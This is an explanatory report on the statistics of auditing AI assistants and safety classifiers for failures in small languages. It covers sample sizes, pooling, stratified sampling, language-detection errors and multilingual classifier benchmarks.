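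One confirmed failure proves that the assistant can make the mistake, and no number of clean conversations can disprove that. It gives only a rough idea of how often the mistake happens, though, since one failure in 200 conversations is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%.

### Comparing a small language with the rest

Monitoring teams also want to know whether an assistant fails more often in one language than in others. A statistical test checks whether the difference in failure rates is larger than chance would usually produce. When no difference exists, a test at the 5% level wrongly finds one 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size, and auditors commonly aim for 80%.

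Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of cases an audit needs. For two groups of equal size, it becomes:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. Telling a rate of 2% from a rate of 1% requires 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 conversations per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, small differences take many more conversations to detect.

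The invented audit has an advantage, since it includes almost a million conversations in other languages. If their failure rate is 1%, chance hardly affects the estimate, and only the variation in the small language matters:

n = [1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98)]² / (0.02 − 0.01)²

The first square root measures the variation to expect if the language's true failure rate is 1%, and the second measures the variation to expect if it is 2%. The formula gives about 980 conversations, and an exact calculation gives somewhat more. A random sample would need 4.9 million conversations to include that many in the language.

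An audit of only 200 conversations would usually miss a doubled failure rate. At the 1% rate seen elsewhere, it would find two failures on average. At 2%, it would find four on average, but the difference is statistically significant only if there are at least six, which would happen just 21% of the time. The true rate would have to be about 4% for the audit to have 80% power.

Published audits have the same problem. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) examined a content moderation system for differences between languages. The smallest group, items whose language was unknown, included only 12 harmless items. The system wrongly flagged harmless items about 8 percentage points more often in this group than in English, but one more or one fewer flagged item would change the group's rate by about the same amount. The test had 11% power to detect a gap that size. The system would have had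 to flag nearly half of the group's harmless items for the test to reach 80% power.

In medicine, *KAISEN* (2026) audited models that predict patients' risks, using 78 subgroups with a median of 308 patients. The smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. The paper's simulation suggests that detecting a gap of 0.05 on its fairness measure takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, while its simpler formula suggests that fewer than 1,000 would be enough. By either estimate, the 54 subgroups with fewer than 500 patients were too small.

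*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant, however badly the system treats them. If an assistant fails in 30% of conversations elsewhere, two failures in two conversations with a group are not significant at the usual 5% level, because a 30% failure rate would produce that result 9% of the time.

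A test that finds no significant difference is poor evidence of equal service when the group is small. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a method for finding unfair treatment detected the same artificial gap in 9% of runs when the group had five members and in 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends describing such small groups as "unresolved" and looking for other evidence, such as how the system reaches its decisions. For a language, that could mean checking whether the developer had any training text in it or ever tested the assistant with its speakers.

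### How an average hides a small group

A team that looks only at the overall failure rate has almost no chance of noticing the problem. Dilution is the disappearance of a small group's failures in an average or cluster dominated by larger groups. Suppose the assistant fails in 10% of conversations in the invented language and 1% of all others. The overall rate is:

0.0002 × 10% + 0.9998 × 1% = 1.0018%

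If conversations in the language fail ten times as often as usual, the overall failure rate rises by 0.0018 percentage points. The standard error of a failure rate p, its typical random variation from sample to sample, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of conversations (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). For a 1% failure rate and a million conversations, the standard error is about 0.01 percentage points, more than five times the increase.

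If the language had the normal 1% failure rate, the sample would contain about 10,000 failures, and chance would typically move that number up or down by 100. The language's higher failure rate adds 18. Even if the assistant failed in all 200 conversations, the total would rise by only 198, which is barely distinguishable from chance. A small change in what other users ask about could have a larger effect.

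A larger sample does little to help a team that never breaks down its results by language. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) describes two systems that produce inflected forms of Japanese verbs. Both averaged about 97% accuracy over repeated training runs, which obscured the fact that their errors were concentrated in rare types of verb. The paper uses a "disparity ratio", which divides a group's share of the errors by its share of the data. In the invented audit, the language supplies 0.02% of the conversations and 0.2% of the failures, so its ratio is 10, which would reveal the problem to a team that calculated it.

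### Repeated conversations from the same accounts

The formulas above treat every conversation as independent, but one person's conversations often resemble each other. If a nurse uses the assistant every day to translate appointment times, the same mistake may appear again and again, while people who use it for recipes never encounter it. Two hundred conversations from 20 people contain less information than 200 from different people. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

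design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of conversations per account, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same account. If ρ is 0, conversations from the same account are no more alike than conversations from different accounts. If ρ is 1, each account's conversations either all succeed or all fail. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

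If an audit samples ten conversations from each of 20 accounts and the correlation within accounts (ρ) is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 200 conversations then give about as much information as 105 independent ones. If ρ is 1, the design effect is 10 and they give only as much information as 20.

Kaur warns that the effective sample size is a shortcut that can mislead when failures are rare. With an effective sample size of 105, the detection formula suggests that reviewers would miss a 0.5% failure rate 59% of the time. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between accounts, gives about 50% for the same correlation. Both figures are clearly worse than the original 37%.

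Miller found that accounting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a test that asks several questions about each passage of text. The same adjustment nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, a test that translates the same mathematics questions into many languages. Researchers who count every translation of a question as a separate observation may therefore overstate how precise their results are.

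The correction matters less when many people use the language. A random sample of one conversation in a thousand will rarely include the same account twice, unless a few heavy users produce most of the traffic. In a small language, those heavy users could be a translator, a school that shares one login, or an enthusiast testing the assistant. A company can check for this by counting how many accounts produced the 200 conversations.

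Published results do not always include enough detail for readers to calculate how often a user would encounter a failure. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but reported only the number of prompts affected, so readers cannot tell how many of the responses were worse than a refusal.

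### False alarms from many comparisons

Breaking down the results prevents dilution but requires many more tests. A company that checks 100 languages for 20 types of failure makes 2,000 comparisons. Even if the assistant served every language equally well, tests at the 5% level would produce about 100 false alarms. The number may be lower when failures are rare, because failures come in whole numbers and no threshold may give a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. In the example with 200 conversations, a language with the normal 1% failure rate reaches the threshold of six failures only 1.6% of the time, so 2,000 such tests would produce about 32 false alarms.

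*evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, offers two standard corrections. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. It compares the strongest result with a threshold of 5% divided by 2,000, the next with 5% divided by 1,999 and so on, and stops at the first result that misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported, so its threshold is easier to meet when many results are strong.

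Strict correction for multiple comparisons makes small groups even harder to assess. Under the first threshold in Holm's method, the invented language would need 11 failures in 200 conversations to be flagged, instead of six. The chance of detecting a doubled failure rate would fall from 21% to about 0.3%. That standard is reasonable for a public claim that an assistant discriminates against a language, but it is too strict when the result only determines which conversations a reviewer reads next, because reading six conversations unnecessarily takes little time.

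Ranking languages from best to worst creates a similar problem, because one language will come last even if the system treats them all alike. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) simulated a system with the same 10% error rate in every language. With 200 test cases in each of 20 languages, the best and worst measured error rates differed by 7.9 percentage points on average. With 800 cases in each, the gap was still 4 points.

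The team recommends comparing the observed gap with the gap that appears after randomly shuffling the results among the languages. The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, was unreliable here. When the true gap was 10 points, its 95% intervals included that value only 64% to 76% of the time.

Sabadin and colleagues also calculated how many cases an audit needs to detect one badly served language. If the error rate in other languages is 10%, about 200 cases per language give 80% power to detect a rate 10 percentage points higher, and about 800 are enough for a rate 5 points higher. An audit needs that many cases for every combination of language and failure type it reports, so 100 languages and 20 types of failure would require 400,000 cases at 200 each.

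### Rare behaviour in Clio

Clio has these limits and some of its own. Tamkin and colleagues call its unsuitability for rare behaviour a "fundamental" limitation, one that comes from its design, unlike errors that better models might reduce.

Clio's clusters are also a poor basis for estimating failure rates. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that they cannot support strong claims about how common different harms are. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and a model required to name a problem in every conversation will find one even where the assistant behaved well. Anthropic recommends measuring frequency with classifiers that sort conversations into fixed categories.

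Such a classifier would still need enough conversations to find failures. The runs for outside researchers each used about 250,000 conversations, so a language with 0.02% of the traffic would supply about 50. If a perfect classifier found no failures in those 50, the true failure rate in that language could still be as high as about 6%.

Even with a large sample, Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, because it may miss harmful conversations through errors in the process or deliberate evasion. A company can adjust the rule of three for missed failures only if it knows what share of failures it misses. If reviewers or software recognise half of all failures, finding none in 200 conversations puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3% instead of 1.5%. If nobody has measured the share missed in the language being audited, finding none sets no reliable upper limit.

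## Getting more information from small samples

A random sample represents each language in proportion to its traffic, so it contains few conversations in small languages. A company can learn more about these languages without reading more conversations overall by choosing the conversations differently, combining results from several languages or months, or writing its own test prompts. Each method has drawbacks, and some can hide the failures the company is looking for.

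### Reserving places for small languages

Suppose a company can review 100,000 conversations a month. A random sample would include about 20 conversations in a language that makes up 0.02% of traffic. With stratified sampling, the company chooses how many conversations to review in each language. It could review 500 in each of 100 small languages, for a total of 50,000, and draw the other 50,000 from the rest of the traffic.

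| | Random sample | 500 reserved places |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the language | 20 | 500 |
| Chance of finding a failure that affects 1% of them | 18% | 99% |
| Highest failure rate compatible with a clean result | 13.9% | 0.6% |
| Standard error of the overall rate, if that rate is 1% | 0.031 points | 0.044 points |

Halving the main sample makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the standard error rises by a factor of at most √2, or about 41%. Few decisions would depend on that difference. Even 500 places would usually be too few to detect a doubling of the failure rate from a normal 1% to 2%, though they are enough to detect a rate of just under 3%.

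The company also can't simply count failures across the whole audit any more. Suppose each of the 100 languages has 0.02% of the traffic, and the assistant fails in 10% of their conversations and 1% of all others. Reviewers would find 5,000 failures in the reserved places and 500 in the rest, which is 5.5% of the audit. To correct for this, analysts weight each conversation by the number it represents, which is one divided by its chance of selection. If the service handles a billion conversations a month, each small language has 200,000, so each of its 500 sampled conversations represents 400. Each conversation from the main traffic represents 19,600:

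overall rate = (5,000 × 400 + 500 × 19,600) / 1,000,000,000 = 1.18%

Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Pinterest uses a similar estimator to monitor its traffic, according to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026).

Ko, Ziani and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes*, showed what proportional sampling does to small groups. They simulated the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau, using data from Nebraska. The income estimate for the whole population met its error target, but estimates for Native American, Black and Asian residents had larger errors than those for white residents. Ko and colleagues instead set an acceptable error for each group and work out the sample it needs:

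n ≥ C / (α × γ²)

Here C is the variance of the results within the group, γ is the largest acceptable error and α is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For a failure rate near 1%, C is about 0.0099, so getting an estimate within one percentage point of the true rate 90% of the time requires 990 conversations. That figure is conservative, and a standard approximation gives about 270. Neither figure depends on the group's share of the traffic, so a language with 0.02% of the traffic needs about as many conversations as English.

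Margins of error also need care in small strata. The usual 95% interval, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *CleanScore* (2026), which presents a method for auditing benchmarks, tested this interval on samples of 50 items from a population of 1,000 in which the outcome was rare. The interval contained the true value only 91.3% of the time, compared with 94.7% for samples of 200. If reviewers find no failures, the Wald interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is zero.

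Finding enough conversations is a separate problem. If a language makes up 0.02% of the traffic, software has to check the language of about 2.5 million conversations to find 500 that use it. *ProxyGuard* (2026) similarly notes that finding 500 records from a group that makes up 2% of a population may mean screening 25,000.

Some languages will have fewer than 500 conversations in a month. If a language has only 120, reviewers can read them all. If six contain failures, the failure rate for that month is 5%, with no sampling error. But the company also wants to know how the assistant will behave next month. For that purpose, 120 conversations are a small sample, compatible with a failure rate from about 2% to 11%.

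Conversations in one language are a poor substitute for scarce conversations in another. *INSURE-Dial* (2026), a collection of phone calls to health insurers, used quotas for different kinds of call and filled scarce categories with calls from the closest category available. A medium-length call may be a fair replacement for a long one, but filling an Igala quota with Yoruba conversations would not show how a system performs in Igala.

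Published audits of real conversations that set sampling quotas by language are hard to find. INSURE-Dial based its quotas on features such as call length and outcome, and Kawano and colleagues write mainly about types of task and conversation. Zhang and colleagues gave their ten languages equal weight, but they used test prompts rather than messages from users.

### Pooling results across groups

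When a group has too little data of its own, statisticians can combine its results with those of similar groups. Statistical agencies call this small-area estimation because they developed it for places where a national survey reached few people.

The US Census Bureau uses it to decide where voters are entitled to help in their own language. The Voting Rights Act requires a county or town to provide voting materials in a minority language if two conditions hold. The group's voting-age citizens with limited English must number more than 10,000 or exceed 5% of all voting-age citizens there, and their illiteracy rate must be above the national rate. The Bureau makes these decisions every five years, as its *Section 203 Language Determinations* explains. In 2021 it had to cover 73 language groups in nearly 8,000 places, and for some combinations of group and place the survey had reached only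 one person.

*Statistical Methodology (2021) for Voting Rights Act, Section 203 Determinations* (Slud, Franco and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Census Bureau handles small samples. The Bureau fits a separate model for each language group, assuming that members of the same group are similar in different places. Each model also uses facts about each place, such as the share of people who speak a language other than English at home. For some of the smallest groups, the Bureau estimates a single rate from everyone in the group. Most decisions about which communities would receive translated ballots were the same as they would have been without the models, but the models changed some in each direction.

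The Bureau pools data within one language group. An AI company could similarly combine conversations in one language from several countries or products. Pooling across languages requires the stronger assumption that an assistant's failures in one language help predict its failures in another.

A common version is the Fay–Herriot model, which Das and Drechsler (2026), in *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation*, apply to poverty rates in 2,462 areas of the United States. It is a hierarchical model, meaning that it treats each group's true rate as one draw from a wider distribution of rates. The estimate is a weighted average:

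estimate = w × the group's own rate + (1 − w) × the rate predicted from other groups

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance of the group's own rate)

When a group has plenty of data, its sampling variance is small, so w is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to the group's own rate, while a group with little data gets an estimate close to the prediction.

Suppose reviewers find three failures in 50 conversations, a raw rate of 6%. Results from other languages suggest a rate of 1%, and they are consistent enough to count as much as 200 conversations in this language. Statisticians call this starting information a prior. The pooled estimate is:

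(3 + 2) / (50 + 200) = 2%

The 2 in the numerator is 1% of 200. The weight w is 50/250, or 0.2, and 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% also gives 2%.

Lowering the estimate this much is justified because several failures in a small sample can occur by chance. If the true rate were 1%, three or more failures in 50 conversations would occur only 1.4% of the time, but a company that checks 100 languages with that same true rate should expect one or two such results. Pooling keeps the company from treating every one of them as a serious problem.

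If the language's true failure rate is 6%, however, pooling understates it. The estimate would rise to only about 3.5% after 200 conversations and 5.2% after 1,000. The pooled 95% interval can also miss the true rate. With three failures in 50 conversations, it runs from about 0.7% to 4%. An interval based only on those 50 conversations is much wider, from about 1% to 17%, but it includes the true rate.

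### Testing the assumption behind pooling

A prior worth 200 conversations at a 1% failure rate implies that only about one language in 40 has a failure rate above 2.8%, and that a rate above 6% almost never occurs. If analysts derived this prior mainly from large, well-tested languages, they would have no evidence that it holds for small ones. As *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes, knowing how groups vary in general does not remove the uncertainty about one group with little data.

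In *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) tested pooling on simulated scores from a US mathematics assessment, so they knew the true averages. They estimated average scores for racial groups with fewer than 62 sampled students in a state, the assessment's usual minimum for publication. A standard hierarchical model's 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time in the ten states most like the rest of the country, and only 50% of the time in the ten least like it. The simulated data matched some of the model's assumptions, which favored the model.

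Yavuz and Kaplan also tried a model that pools less where states differ more. Its intervals contained the true value 93% of the time in both sets of states, but its estimates were further off. In the less typical states, its average error was 10.7 points, compared with 7.5 for the standard model. The standard model's estimates were more accurate, but they looked much more reliable than they were.

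Kawano and colleagues found that pooling improved estimates on both a benchmark and conversations from a deployed AI agent. They had grades for every item, so they could compare estimates from small samples with the full data. The 95% intervals contained the full-data value about as often as they should. But the researchers warn that estimates for the smallest groups depend most on the model's assumptions. They propose checking on held-back data whether pooling helps before adopting it, although a language with 50 conversations has little data to hold back.

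The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that data from other languages can help predict which replies in a language are safe, but not which prompts are unusually hard in that language. When the team left out one language, their model still predicted well which of its replies were safe, scoring 0.875 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Including a term for prompts that are unusually hard in one language did not change the score, because the other languages contain no information about that term for the omitted language. Pooling would similarly miss a mistake such as giving the wrong hour for an operation if the other languages in the pool count hours from midnight.

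A prior can allow for exceptions, like the "horseshoe" prior that Zhang and colleagues used for prompt-specific difficulty. A simpler version for languages might assume that 95% of them fit the prior in the example and 5% are badly served. The badly served languages would get a weak prior, centered on a 10% failure rate and given the weight of ten conversations. Three failures in 50 conversations would then raise the chance that a language is badly served from 5% to about 20%, and its estimated failure rate would be 2.9%. That is weak evidence of a problem, but a good reason to read more conversations in the language.

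### Adding automated scores

Companies can also use the conversations that nobody has read. In prediction-powered inference, an automated judge scores every conversation in a language, and people score a random sample of them. The company then corrects the judge's overall rate by the average difference between the people's scores and the judge's in that sample. Suppose the judge marks 3% of 10,000 conversations as failures. In a random sample of 200, reviewers find 12 failures and the judge found 6. The judge's rate was 3 percentage points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 6%.

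This is more precise than using the 200 conversations alone, but only if the judge's scores predict the reviewers' scores well. Kawano and colleagues describe a version that gives the judge's scores less weight when they are poor predictors. It sets that weight using data from all groups together, so a judge that works well in English and badly in Yoruba could get too much weight in Yoruba. The correction would still remove the judge's average error there, but the estimate could be less precise than one based on the human reviews alone.

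### Collecting evidence over time

Randomly sampling 20 conversations a month takes just over two years to reach 500. A sample collected this slowly is useful for finding mistakes that persist until someone fixes them, but much less useful for finding a problem that begins with an update. If the failure rate is 1% from January to September and 10% from October to December, the figure for the year is 3.25%, which is not the failure rate of either version of the assistant. The same accounts may also appear in more than one month, which reduces the effective sample size.

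A team that repeats an ordinary significance test after every conversation and stops at the first significant result will eventually get a false alarm. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) avoid this with tests that work like a series of bets.

In a simple version, the team starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the failure rate is 5%, not 1%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 5 (0.05/0.01), and each successful conversation multiplies it by about 0.96 (0.95/0.99). If the true rate is 1% or less, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks. Three failures in 50 conversations bring the stake to about 18. The team can then keep reading conversations without raising that 5% limit, and a fourth failure in the next 35 or so would take the stake past 20, enough to conclude that the rate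 is above 1%. If the true rate is 5%, the average number of conversations needed to reach 20 is between about 73 and 112.

Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor choose what to examine next, based on the results so far. They tried this on a language model that extracted details such as housing problems from clinical notes. The model's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the type of detail, and the automated auditor learned to concentrate on the types with the lowest accuracy. Across the experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after only about 20 observations.

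That number does not apply to small languages. The experiments tested for failures in groups that made up at least 5% of the data, 250 times the share of a language with 0.02%. Auditors with weaker sampling strategies often passed systems that had a serious failure, because they seldom sampled the affected group. An adaptive audit also cannot estimate an average failure rate, because it deliberately oversamples difficult cases.

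### Screening for suspicious conversations

Reviewers find more failures per hour if software first picks out conversations that look suspicious, but the software can miss some failures. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that reviewing only the selected items can never set a useful limit on how many relevant ones the software missed, so reviewers have to sample the rejected items too.

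Suppose a language has 10,000 conversations in a month. The software flags 200 of them, and reviewers find 30 failures among those. They also read 300 of the 9,800 unflagged conversations and find none. There could be nearly 100 failures among the unflagged conversations, in which case the software caught only about a quarter of the total. To rule out even ten missed failures with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 2,500 unflagged conversations and find no failures.

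Selecting conversations by complaint can also bias the results. Kawano and colleagues showed this with PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users had rated every reply. They sampled rejected replies at about twice the rate of other replies, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The estimates of satisfaction were wrong, and a larger sample did not correct them. In the hospital case, selecting by complaint would probably miss the woman's conversation, because she did not complain in the chat.

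A company can screen for failures and still measure failure rates if it keeps the screened messages separate from a sample chosen without screening. *RealCompanion* (2026), which tests how well models understand people from long records of real conversations, has 1,227 messages chosen without regard to whether they required the model to remember anything. The researchers searched 11,581 unused messages for ones that required memory and added 373 of them. They used only the first group to calculate rates for the traffic.

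Some failures affect groups that nobody thought to define, such as people with one rare disease who write in English. A company could look for these failures by choosing unusual conversations. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that starts with one request and repeatedly adds the one least like any already chosen. This finds rare requests that a random sample would miss, but it also picks near-duplicates from automated templates, and the company cannot use the resulting sample to estimate how common a problem is. The method may also miss the hospital letter, because requests to translate medical letters are not unusual.

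### Writing test prompts

Even if a language has only five conversations a month, its speakers can write 500 prompts for the company to test. The prompts can also target a suspected mistake. For example, if a language counts hours from dawn and the assistant always gets these times wrong, it will fail the first prompt about an appointment. A handful of prompts could therefore reveal an error that an audit of thousands of conversations might miss.

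Researchers can send the same prompt repeatedly, whereas a real conversation happens only once. Repetition matters more in small languages because Zhang and colleagues found that low-resource languages had more prompts that produced a safe answer on some attempts and an unsafe one on others. A single attempt could easily mislead researchers about how the assistant handles a prompt.

Like other tests written in advance, these prompts reveal only problems that somebody has thought of. As with harmful requests, the failure rate on the prompts also differs from the rate that users encounter. To estimate the users' rate from the test results, a company needs prompts that resemble what users ask, and it still needs real conversations to find out how often the subject comes up.

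## Errors in language detection, classifiers and automated judges

The sample sizes calculated so far are right only if software identifies every conversation's language correctly and reviewers or automated judges recognise every failure. Both make mistakes, and often make more in the languages with the smallest samples. Reading more conversations does not help, because a larger sample contains the same proportion of errors.

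### Finding a rare language

Suppose a random sample of a million conversations includes 200 in a particular language. A language detector with 95% recall finds 95% of them, or 190. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also wrongly assigns one in a thousand of the other conversations to that language, or about 1,000. Only 16% of the conversations it labels as the language are in that language.

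This share is the detector's precision, and *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) gives a formula for it:

precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

Here x is the language's share of the traffic, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. The paper's example is a language with 10,000 pages among 100 billion on the web. If a detector had 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, less than 0.1% of the text it collected would be in that language. The same detector would have a precision above 99% on a test set with balanced classes.

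A false-positive rate of 0.1% is realistic for a good detector. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used detectors. On 76 languages that seven of them cover, the average false-positive rate ranged from 0.1% to 1.4%. At 1.4%, the 190 correct labels would be mixed with about 14,000 wrong ones. The rate also varies by language. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a pipeline for collecting web text, false positives are often rare for a small language unlike any large one, but a detector may mistake text in a large language for a closely related small one.

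These errors can fill many of the reserved places in a stratified sample with conversations in other languages. To fill 500 places, the company screens 2.5 million conversations. The detector labels about 2,975 of them as the language, but only 475 of those labels are correct, so a random 500 of the labeled conversations include only about 80 in the language. If none of those 80 contains a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%, compared with 0.6% if all 500 were in the language and free of failures. If the assistant fails in 10% of conversations in the language and 1% of others, the measured rate is about 2.4%. A reviewer who speaks the language would notice the wrong conversations immediately, so the errors do the most damage when software both sorts and scores the conversations.

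A company could accept a label only when two detectors agree. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) found that combining detectors raises precision but substantially reduces coverage of low-resource languages. If requiring agreement cut the false-positive rate to 0.01% and recall to 60%, precision would rise to about 55%, but the company would miss 80 of the 200 conversations. Those would probably be the short, misspelled or mixed-language ones, so the remaining 120 would no longer represent the language's users.

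Clio identifies languages with a language model, which may work less well than a specialised detector. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compared GPT-5 with GlotLID, the best specialised detector in their tests. They used F1, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100. GPT-5 scored 91.8 against GlotLID's 93.5 on the 76 common languages, but 66.6 against 90.6 on African languages.

GlotLID's scores are probably too high for its smallest languages, because its training and test data often both come from religious texts. On web text labeled by native speakers, it scored 68.6 across the languages it covers. Even that test may be too easy, because the researchers used existing detectors to find text for the speakers to label, so text that no detector recognizes was unlikely to be included.

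### Dialects, mixed languages and unmarked groups

Some messages have no single correct language label. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set of difficult cases, includes the sentence "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. In text collected from the web, one of the most frequent errors is mistaking a smaller language for its better-known relative. The smaller language then loses part of its sample, and its failures are hidden in the larger language's average.

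Native speakers disagree about some labels too. In the CommonLID data, 67,625 lines had labels from more than one person, and the labels differed for 2,137. More than half of those disagreements were about which kind of Arabic a line was in. Clio avoids this question because Tamkin and colleagues instructed the model to answer, for example, "Arabic" and not "Tripolitanian Arabic". This makes the labels more consistent, but a breakdown by language then cannot show whether Claude misunderstands people in Tripoli.

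Mixed and informal writing causes other errors. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a simple tool to remove English lines from their data, but they had to exempt Scottish Gaelic, Irish, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona because it mistook too many lines in those languages for English. They also deleted digits before running the detectors, which made them more reliable on messy text. But many Moroccans type Arabic in Latin letters, with digits for some consonants, so the same step would remove those consonants from their words.

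For other small communities, companies have no label. Clio can screen conversations with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user mentions a particular rare disease, but this has the same problem: even a low error rate can produce mostly irrelevant results. If 20 conversations in a million concern the disease and the screening wrongly selects 0.1% of the rest, only about 2% of the selected conversations will be relevant, even if it finds all 20. Conversations from a congregation or a group of dialect speakers who write in standard English may contain nothing that software could use to identify the community.

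### Clio's test in 15 languages

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 conversations written by Claude, spread evenly over 15 languages. Each conversation belonged to one of 20 known topics, such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations, then matched each cluster to a topic. It put 94% of conversations under the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

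That gap is hardly larger than chance would produce. Even if Clio were equally accurate in all 15 languages, a sample of about 1,300 conversations per language would produce an average gap of about 2.3 percentage points between the best and worst. The results are therefore good evidence that Clio identifies ordinary topics about equally well in these languages.

The other 13 were Ukrainian, Spanish, Japanese, Mandarin Chinese, French, Russian, Hindi, Portuguese, Catalan, Armenian, Arabic, Afrikaans and Turkish. The test did not include Bengali, Urdu, Tamil, Burmese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba or Amharic. Some of the tested languages have fairly few speakers, but all have standard written forms and considerable amounts of digital text.

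Claude also generated the conversations, so they probably contained few of the spellings, dialect words and mixed-language sentences that people use. A model is likely to interpret text from its own model family more accurately than text from an unfamiliar speaker. The test measured whether Clio found the topic, not whether it identified the language or detected a bad reply.

The breakdown by language covers only harmless topics. On a separate set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%, and Tamkin and colleagues did not report it by language. They attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to write and process such material and part to overlapping categories. They also found a strong correlation (0.84) between Claude's and humans' ratings of how concerning a conversation was, but they used only 200 conversations and did not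 divide these by language either.

### Safety classifiers outside English

Before AI assistants arrived, researchers already knew that classifiers could misread particular groups. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that toxicity classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English as when they were not. Today's safety classifiers are mostly language models and handle far more languages, but their accuracy still varies widely.

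*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 classifiers in English and other languages. The table gives F1 scores for five of them on two sets of test prompts, MultiJail and XSafety.

| Classifier | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, multilingual | XSafety, English | XSafety, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5) | 93.9 | 86.4 | 72.1 | 35.3 |
| OpenAI Omni Moderation | 82.6 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 22.5 |
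| Llama Guard 3 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 60.8 | 25.7 |
| DuoGuard | 89.2 | 41.8 | 61.2 | 26.0 |
| MD Judge | 91.2 | 38.5 | 69.0 | 17.2 |

MD Judge ranked second of these five on English MultiJail prompts and last on multilingual ones, so a company that chose a classifier by its English score could get one that performs poorly in other languages. The size of the gap between English and multilingual scores also depends on the test. Llama Guard 3's multilingual score was less than two points below its English score on MultiJail, but 35 points below on XSafety.

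PolyGuard was trained on 17 languages, none native to sub-Saharan Africa. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), Llama Guard supports only eight: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai.

Azime and colleagues tested classifiers in ten African languages. About half of the prompts were harmful, so random guessing would score about 50 on F1. Nearly half of the specialised safety classifiers scored 53.1 or lower. General-purpose language models did better, which suggests that the specialised training had not carried over well to these languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which also covers ten African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English and calls English results "a deceptive ceiling".

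The gap was smaller in Southeast Asia. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in seven of the region's languages. Scores for detecting harmful prompts were five to six points out of 100 lower than in English, and were lowest in Tamil and Burmese. Local subjects could be a bigger obstacle than language. In English, GPT-4o scored 94.9 on general prompts but only 65.2 on requests for content that breaks local norms or rules. Human annotators also disagreed more about these requests, for example over criticism of Thailand's royal family.

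Some classifiers make the opposite mistake and flag too many harmless prompts. The smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) missed only 8.7% of harmful prompts in Southeast Asian languages, but it flagged 62.7% of harmless ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 conversations were harmful, it would flag about 91 of them along with more than 6,200 harmless ones. A reviewer would have to read about 70 flagged conversations, on average, to find one that was harmful.

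Training a classifier in the language itself can close most of the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) trained a separate classifier for English and each of ten South Asian languages. Their accuracy on prompts ranged from 83.6% in Tamil to 86.4% in English. But the ten South Asian languages all have millions of speakers, and smaller languages often lack the data even to test a classifier. *SEA-Guard* (2026) covers eight languages used in Southeast Asia and leaves out Khmer, Lao and more than 700 other languages and dialects because no benchmarks exist for them.

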